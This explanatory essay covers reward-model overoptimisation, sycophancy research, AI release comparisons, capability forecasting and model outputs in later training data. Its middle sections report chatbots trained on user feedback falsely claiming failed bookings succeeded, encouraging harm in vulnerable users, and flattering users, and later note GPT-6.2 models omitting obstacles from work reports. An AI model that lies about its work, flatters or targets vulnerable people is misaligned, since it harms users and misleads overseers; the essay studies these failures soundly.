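Their experiment needed many judgements, which would have been expensive to collect from people. They therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and defined its scores as the true quality, or gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90% of these to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model to score well on the smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

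For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model, π, and the starting model, π_init, so it grows as training changes what the model is likely to write. The constant α reflects how much true quality improves as the score rises, and β reflects how quickly the two diverge. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

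Suppose, for example, that α is 1, β is 0.4, and the small reward model's score equals d. In the real experiments, this score eventually rose roughly in line with d.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Measured score | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 256 | 16 | −1.74 |

R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). Here the peak is at about d = 4.5, with a true gain of 1.79. A developer who saw only the measured score would keep training past this point and end up with a worse model than they started with.

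Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because training pushes a model towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which was also Meta's problem with V12. For example, they had seen models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

They also tested best-of-n sampling, the method Chai's app used to choose among four replies. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge", with a measured score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked one about a tornado, and the measured score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Results from a single question are noisy, and the gold model's scores were themselves an imperfect measure of quality.

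Larger reward models delayed the decline. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models performed little better than chance. The KL penalty used in InstructGPT had much the same effect as stopping training early. It gave no better quality at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve described methods such as direct preference optimisation, which don't train a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

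Fresh feedback should help, which is one argument for learning from each release. In the example, a single run to d = 8 gains 1.35. If the developer instead trains in four stages of length 2, collecting new judgements and refitting the reward model before each, the formula gives a gain of 1.45 per stage, or 5.8 in total. Gao and colleagues did not test this benefit but derived it by assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage can be added together.

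The calculation also assumes that the new judgements are right, which was true by definition in the experiment because the gold model supplied them. But ChatGPT's users may reward an answer that is bad for them, and collecting more of their ratings would then repeat the error. Gao and colleagues identify this gap between what judges choose and what people really want as a second source of over-optimisation, which their experiment could not measure.

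The A/B results suggest that this second source mattered more for HH. When Meta over-optimised V12, engagement fell in the test, which revealed the problem. Users liked HH and came back to it, so the thumbs reward had probably predicted their reactions well enough, and the mistake was to treat those reactions as a measure of a good answer.

### Whether people prefer agreement

Researchers at Anthropic had already found signs of such a preference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label how 15,000 pairs of responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage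 points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

The team then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 misconceptions, each paired with a reply that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them. The model preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but still preferred the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the team had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts to make it persuasive. Paid human judges also preferred the explained corrections overall, but did so less reliably on harder topics.

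Those judges did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, whereas ChatGPT's ratings come from the same people who wrote the prompts. A user who has just defended a theory is a poor judge of a reply that rejects it. John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, thinks sycophancy probably arises because users rate the replies to their own prompts. In a comment that Lambert quotes, he says the choice between having the prompt's author or someone else rate the reply is important and understudied.

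Human preferences only partly explain sycophancy. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using the preference model from that training to choose the best of several answers reduced two of the three kinds measured. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences were often in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

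Removing openly flattering examples may not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more sycophantic after training on preference data with almost no flattery. In that data, 5.9% of the preferred responses agreed with the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Other models had written the responses, and the tendency seems to have been spread across many ordinary examples, with little in each.

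### Training on simulated users

Other researchers have tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on thumbs ratings and little else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, and the team collected positive and negative ratings. They then trained the model to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked, and used the new version in the next round.

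The conversations covered four kinds of use. In one, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see this and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to question whether the user really wanted to go. In conversations resembling therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

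Few real people would reward such advice, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with most users giving sensible feedback. Only 2% approved of harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It still learned to target them when they were not described as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the other users.

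Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, including some by Sharma and colleagues, did not detect this behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data to the training examples improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the examples. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

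The experiment provides limited evidence about ChatGPT because its users were simulated. They rewarded harmful replies far more consistently than real people would, and another language model wrote the clues that showed which users were vulnerable, which may have made the clues easier to spot. Apart from the attempted remedies, the training used only user feedback, whereas OpenAI also rewards correctness and safety. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic, and the largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters. They chose not to train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so in a commercial product.

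Still, the 2% result exposes a weakness of A/B tests, whose averages can hide harm to a small group of users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If a new version harmed all 70 and slightly pleased everyone else, average satisfaction would rise.

### User signals after the withdrawal

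GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns developing over long conversations. OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

OpenAI was soon worried about growth again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message.

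In December, Altman declared a "code red", an order to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. According to the Journal's report, as reproduced by Low, he called in his memo for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The report also states that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals. That training had greatly increased engagement, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

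Other reporting supports only part of this account. Unnamed sources also told Bloomberg about the memo, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) says Altman did not specify exactly which fixes should come first. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed the code red in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) and said the company had declared others before. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so the company acknowledges that it still uses such feedback but not that it gave the feedback more weight.

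Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy to increase engagement. The quoted words don't establish this, because "better use" could mean giving ratings more weight or filtering out the ones that reward flattery. But the mention of LM Arena is a reason for concern, since it ranks models by which of two answers people like at first sight.

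### Would longer-term satisfaction be a better measure?

In its first post about the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would reveal some mistakes that thumbs-up ratings don't show. Someone praised for a bad business plan may be delighted that evening, but would give a more useful answer about whether the advice helped if asked six months later, after the business had failed.

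HH's users were more likely to come back each day, so a measure of daily return would have favoured it too. Even a month of heavy use doesn't show that users are doing well, and it can be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

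Satisfaction surveys can also miss harm. A person who wrongly believes, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that they have made a great mathematical discovery may stay satisfied for months. People who stop using the product because it harmed them may never answer the survey.

The delay is also awkward because OpenAI was updating GPT-4o so often that it would probably have released two more versions by the time it had six months of results for one. It could keep a small group of users on the old version, but they would be exposed for longer to any harm it caused.

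Using long-term satisfaction as a reward could make manipulation worse. Training a chatbot for satisfaction over several months might reward it for making users dependent on it, whereas training for the next thumbs-up doesn't reward dependence that develops later. Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. However, the training was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

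It would be safer to use long-term satisfaction to check a finished model than to train one, and to combine that check with tests that do not depend on users' approval. In one such test, from 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed a chatbot the same poem or argument with different messages, one saying that the user liked it and another that the user disliked it, and compared the feedback. If the praise changes with the user's opinion, the model is sycophantic. Williams and colleagues' models, which targeted vulnerable users, passed tests of this kind, so OpenAI would also need to look closely at conversations with vulnerable people, whose experience would not show up in an average.

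## GPT-5 and the expectation that each model is better, 2023–2026

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was far stronger on most benchmarks, yet so many people objected that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Whether a new model is better than the one it replaces depends on what people use it for, although they tend to assume it will be better.

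### The launch and the router

Fortune (2025) reported that some users missed models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and developers complained that performance had got worse. Many people blamed the router.

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model answered the harder ones. Software called a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit.

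OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on measured correctness and on user signals, including when people switched models and which responses they preferred. If people who asked about tax kept switching to the reasoning model, the router could learn to send tax questions there. ChatGPT could then improve without any change to the models. But someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch, so the router also needed the measure of correctness. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture and training data among the things OpenAI did not disclose, so outsiders could not tell how much weight each signal had.

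The router made it hard to judge whether GPT-5 was an improvement, because two people asking similar questions could get answers from models of very different strength. Scores for a later release give an idea of the gap. On an index described below, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and its faster version, GPT-5.5 Instant, scores 143.6, a difference that the best models take about a year to gain. The day after the launch, Altman also said that the router had stopped working for part of the first day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", so some of the early complaints were about a software fault.

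### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI (2026) later explained that it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. People who had spent months learning how to get good story ideas from GPT-4o would lose some of that skill with any replacement, even a better one. The complaint about warmth is harder to assess, since GPT-4o's warmth was mixed with the flattery OpenAI was trying to remove.

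OpenAI says this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It mentions improvements to personality, more support for creative work, and controls that let users choose a friendlier tone or adjust the model's enthusiasm. The controls make sense because one default tone can't suit every user. OpenAI gives no figures on whether the people who had asked for GPT-4o liked the new models better.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that these improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks, because users had to pick GPT-4o and most people stay with a default. If only subscribers could pick it and OpenAI counted all users, the share was higher among those who had the choice. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

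GPT-4o remained available to developers through the API, and OpenAI let business customers keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI removed two of its replacements, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, six months after launching them. It removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March, four months after launch, so users now have less time to learn how each model behaves.

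### What the capabilities index measures

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and is useful for comparing models released years apart. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks. A single benchmark can't cover the whole period, because early models fail almost every question on a hard test and recent models correctly answer almost every question on an easy one.

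Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(a\,(C-D)\big)$$

The function σ, which also appears in InstructGPT's reward model, turns the difference into a proportion between 0 and 1. The number a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it 88%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

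GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index when it came out in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores differ slightly between editions of the index, and others give the two models 125.8 and 167. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 173.4, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. This gain of about 47 points in three and a half years is strong evidence that the best available models got much better at the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

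The last version of GPT-4o in the table scores 129.4, more than 20 points below GPT-5, but this is not evidence that GPT-4o's users were wrong, because the index does not measure how pleasant a model is to talk to. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI says it improved in response to users, scores 149.6, slightly below GPT-5. The index shows no progress between those two releases, although someone who had missed GPT-4o might have noticed a lot of improvement.

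### Releases that set no record

Charts of AI progress often show only the models that set a record when they came out. The line on such a chart can never fall, because it leaves out any release that scores below the leader. Measurement error alone can make it rise, even if the models aren't improving. If a hundred equally capable models come out one after another, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the first ten scores will on average be about 3 points above the true value, and the highest of all hundred about 5. Errors of this size can easily produce a new record that beats the old one by a point, but not a rise of 47 points.

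As of September 2026, Epoch AI's table lists 23 models that set a record, either among reasoning models or among the older non-reasoning kind, and about 200 that did not. Many of those without a record were small, cheap models that nobody expected to lead. Others improved on their predecessors but came out after a stronger competitor. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored over 5 points more than Opus 4.1 but set no record. Some of the models without a record scored lower than their predecessors.

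| Earlier release | Later release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 126.2 → 121.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 118.2 → 114.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 144.6 → 143.0 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 150.0 → 149.6 |
| Grok 4.20, February 2026 | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 152.1 → 149.2 |

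None of these falls is certain, and the ranges overlap wherever Epoch AI gives a margin of error for both models. Falls are also the exception. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model gained on five of six steps and lost less than half a point on the other. Three of the five falls in the table came from updates that kept the same name. This fits the rest of the evidence, since new generations usually bring new pre-training or new methods, while an update may only change the balance between things that users want.

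The table includes only released models. It omits GPT-6.1 Astra, however well it scored, because OpenAI cancelled its public release on safety grounds.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

People argued publicly about the first row of the table at the time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, the model's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to prove them right.

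The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried composite numbers, the March version usually still called them prime, while the June version usually called every number composite. In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

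Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. This result is more informative than the first. It suggests that the June version had become worse at following one kind of instruction, but is much weaker evidence about whether it had lost any mathematical ability.

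On the programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks that display neatly in a chat window but stop a program from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test graded the formatting and did not check whether the code was correct. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do with suitable prompting, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a given prompt. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability much the same.

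I think they were right about capability, but software that ran GPT-4's replies automatically still broke in June.

For that customer the June update was a regression. A different prompt might have fixed it, but that was little help if nobody had warned them. The same study also found improvements, including better answers to questions that require several facts.

### Gains and losses in 2026

Releases in late 2026 show the same mixture, even at the top of the index. Mowshowitz lists results for Fable 5.2 beside those of earlier Claude models.

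| Test | Earlier Claude model | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 58.7% (Opus 5.5) | 74.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66.4% (Opus 5.5) | 67.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | 63% | 67% |
| HealthBench | 62% | 60% |
| PhysicianBench | 68% | 64% |
| ProgramBench | 91.2% (Opus 5.5) | 85.6% |

Anthropic called the fall on PhysicianBench noise, which is plausible. If a new model is better on each of 30 tests, but only by one standard error of the comparison, about five will still show a fall by chance. Comparing against the best earlier score also makes falls more likely, since the best of several scores tends to be a lucky one. The drop on ProgramBench is harder to attribute to noise, because Fable 5.2 also scored below Fable 5.1, which had 87.6%.

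GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, divided opinion more sharply. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), scored it 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on its own combined index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first overall on 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but found it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative, and that the model could solve very hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. People who post reactions online are not a representative sample, but Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

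Some faults may make a model look better to its users. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A manager who reads only the reports will see fewer problems and may conclude that the new model is more reliable.

Comparing scores from different editions of an index can also mislead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, on a revised index, Astra scored about 57 and its successor about 62. Comparing the successor's November score with Astra's September score would suggest a gain of 9 points, but the gain on the revised index was about 5.

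A higher score also does not mean a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

### Why shipped updates look better than they are

Developers measure many updates with A/B tests and release the ones that do well. This makes the average measured gain of released updates higher than their true average gain, even if every test is fair.

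Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one. The test will still show some difference, x, because the two groups contain different people. If x follows a normal distribution around zero with standard error s, half of such versions will appear to be improvements. If the company releases only those, their average measured gain is:

$$E[x\mid x>0]=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.8\,s$$

If a company tests 20 useless changes, measures each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and releases those that appear to help, it will release about ten, with an average apparent gain of 0.8 points. These apparent gains add up to 8 points, although users have gained nothing.

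The bias shrinks as the true gain grows, because fewer good versions need luck to pass. All gains in this table are in standard errors.

| True gain | Share of versions released | Average measured gain of those released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 |

If the company adopts a stricter rule and releases a version only when its measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors, just 2.5% of versions with no real improvement will pass, but their measured gains will average 2.3 standard errors. Choosing the best of several candidates adds to the bias. If five equally good versions are tested independently, the highest result will be, on average, about 1.2 standard errors above the true value. OpenAI picked HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, from a group of candidates, so its measured appeal was probably somewhat exaggerated, though the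 later complaints show that chance was not the main problem.

Meta's results for its AI characters probably contain some of this bias, since they leave out rejected candidates. But Meta released V12 even though it tested poorly, so good results weren't a strict requirement for release. Four other versions showed significant gains, and it's unlikely that all of those were due to luck.

A company can get an estimate free of this bias by measuring again after the launch. It can keep a small random group of users on the old version and compare them with users of the new one, using new data that had no part in the decision to release.

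### Predicting loss and predicting skills

If each model were a predictable improvement on the last, a developer could say in advance what the next one would be able to do. For pre-training loss, OpenAI came close with GPT-4. Its technical report describes fitting this formula to smaller models trained in the same way:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term like c. OpenAI made the prediction, which was accurate, shortly after GPT-4's training began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

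Predictions of loss over such a large increase in computation are not very sensitive to errors in the exponent b. In an invented example, c is 1 and the largest small model has a loss of 2. If b is −0.05, ten thousand times the computation reduces the removable part of the loss from 1 to 0.63, for a final loss of 1.63. If the true value of b is −0.055, the final loss is 1.60. An error of 10% in the exponent therefore changes the predicted loss by less than 2%.

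OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into groups by difficulty. Predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, performance had fallen with size across several earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

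Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had argued that this gap is typical of large models. Overall loss falls smoothly with scale, while particular skills can appear abruptly. In their example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect this improvement.

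Some of that abruptness comes from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing tests make gradual progress look like sudden jumps. If the answer to a sum has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.95, the score rises from under 1% to 13% to 81%. A forecaster who measured accuracy on single digits would have anticipated the improvement.

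This helps only when someone knows which skill to measure and how to break it into parts. The jump is still important to a customer who needs the whole sum to be correct. For a dangerous skill, such as completing every step of a cyberattack, the all-or-nothing measure may matter most.

### Why size stopped being a good guide

Until about 2024, a forecaster could assume that the next leading model would take more computation to train than the last. GPT-5 probably broke this pattern. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training computation in total than GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier. GPT-5 still scores more than 12 points higher on the index than GPT-4.5, which scores 137.6.

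The likely explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for its computing power. GPT-4.5 was very large but lacked the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Adding that training to a smaller model gave a larger improvement for the money. Even o1, an earlier reasoning model from December 2024, scores 5 points higher than GPT-4.5.

A forecast based on size alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Forecasters can try to correct for this by counting "effective" computation, which multiplies the real amount by an estimate of how much better the methods have become. But they can estimate the value of a new method only after someone has tried it. Computation still matters, because the same methods should do better with more of it, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-5 had.

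### Extending the trend

Another approach is to extend the past trend without considering its causes. Epoch AI finds that the record for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its forecast for 3 September 2026, made with data from 1 September, was 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra came out that day and scored 166. The forecast for mid-November was 168.0, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, just inside that range.

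Two successes in less than three months are a weak test of the forecast, and its ranges are wide, each covering seven to twelve months of progress at the current rate. The forecast also applies to the next record by any developer, so it doesn't predict whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model will set that record, or whether that model will write code better than its predecessor.

The larger weakness is that trends change. Before reasoning models, the record was rising by about 6 points a year. Someone who had extended that line from February 2025 would have predicted a score of about 145 for September 2026, more than 20 points too low. Epoch AI has estimated that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. Analysts found these changes afterward, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when the next one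 will come.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress in units that are easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model completes. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(k(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k sets the steepness of the curve. h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and k is 0.6, the model should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

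METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5 predicts a horizon of 14.7 hours by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Extending it from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, predicts 9.4 hours. METR later estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, between the two forecasts. However, the forecast from GPT-5 is more than 50% higher than the one from Opus 4.5, and a correction in March 2026 cut METR's values for recent models by up to 20%.

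METR then began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure new models reliably. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it often fails. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizons are therefore little help in judging how fast the models released since then have improved. Longer tasks would help, but each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

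Even a precise horizon would leave out much of what users care about. A developer who lets an agent work unsupervised needs it to succeed far more than half the time, and help with a difficult conversation can't be measured by task length.

### What users discover after release

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its training ends, though all of these forecasts treat its ability as fixed at that point. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to one set of arithmetic word problems raised the accuracy of a version of InstructGPT from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its weights. OpenAI had already been selling access to the model before most people knew how to use this ability.

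Besides better prompts, such methods include giving a model tools, having it check its own work, and sampling several answers and choosing the best. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that most of the methods they surveyed gave gains equivalent to at least five times the training computation on the tasks each was meant for. The software around a model, known as a harness, also affects how well current systems perform. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar games, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with a standard harness and 97.7% with one that used its provider's features.

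Launch-day scores are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full account of what a model can do. Developers assessing dangerous abilities therefore have reason to leave a margin for undiscovered methods and to test a model again after release.

Users' experience with a model complicates comparisons with its successor. When GPT-5 came out, GPT-4o's users had been refining their prompts for more than a year and had no such experience with the new model. Some of the early disappointment would have faded as they learned to use GPT-5, so it was reasonable even for people who would eventually prefer it to ask for more time.

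Developers can also build users' discoveries into the next model. Reasoning models work through problems in steps without anyone telling them to, so the phrase that helped InstructGPT, "Let's think step by step", improves their answers much less. A forecaster who adds the old model's gains from prompting to the new model's score would count the same improvement twice.

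## Model outputs in the training data of later models, 2024–2026

Users' discoveries can also reach a later model without its developer deliberately adding them. Someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula from a chatbot may post it on a forum, but probably not the ones that failed. A later model trained on the forum page therefore learns from an output that a user has already checked, even though no one pressed a feedback button.

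This selection is easy to see in image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of their favorite. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged.

Text is harder to trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pre-trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-written text. But some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek thinks its model may have learned from them indirectly.

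### Did GPT-3.5 learn from GPT-3?

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) claim in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text that included GPT-3 outputs selected by users, and trained GPT-4 on web text that included such outputs from both earlier models.

This claim comes from the paper, not from OpenAI, and the paper's references do not support it. For GPT-3.5, it cites only the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, which is too old to describe GPT-3.5's training data. For GPT-4, it cites the technical report, in which OpenAI mentions public and licensed data but declines to explain how it built the dataset.

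The dates make the claim about GPT-3.5 plausible. The API opened in June 2020, and by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021, so people had more than a year to publish GPT-3's text before then. It is unknown how much they published, or how much of that OpenAI collected. The claim about GPT-4 is weaker, because ChatGPT's users could post GPT-3.5's answers only after its release, and the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training text is older than that.

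### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues simulated the process with puzzles, because software can check whether a solution works. They generated 1,000 tasks of each of three kinds:

- In Blocksworld, the model rearranges between two and ten stacked blocks to match a target.
- In Rovers, it directs up to five Mars rovers that analyse soil and rock, take pictures and send back the results.
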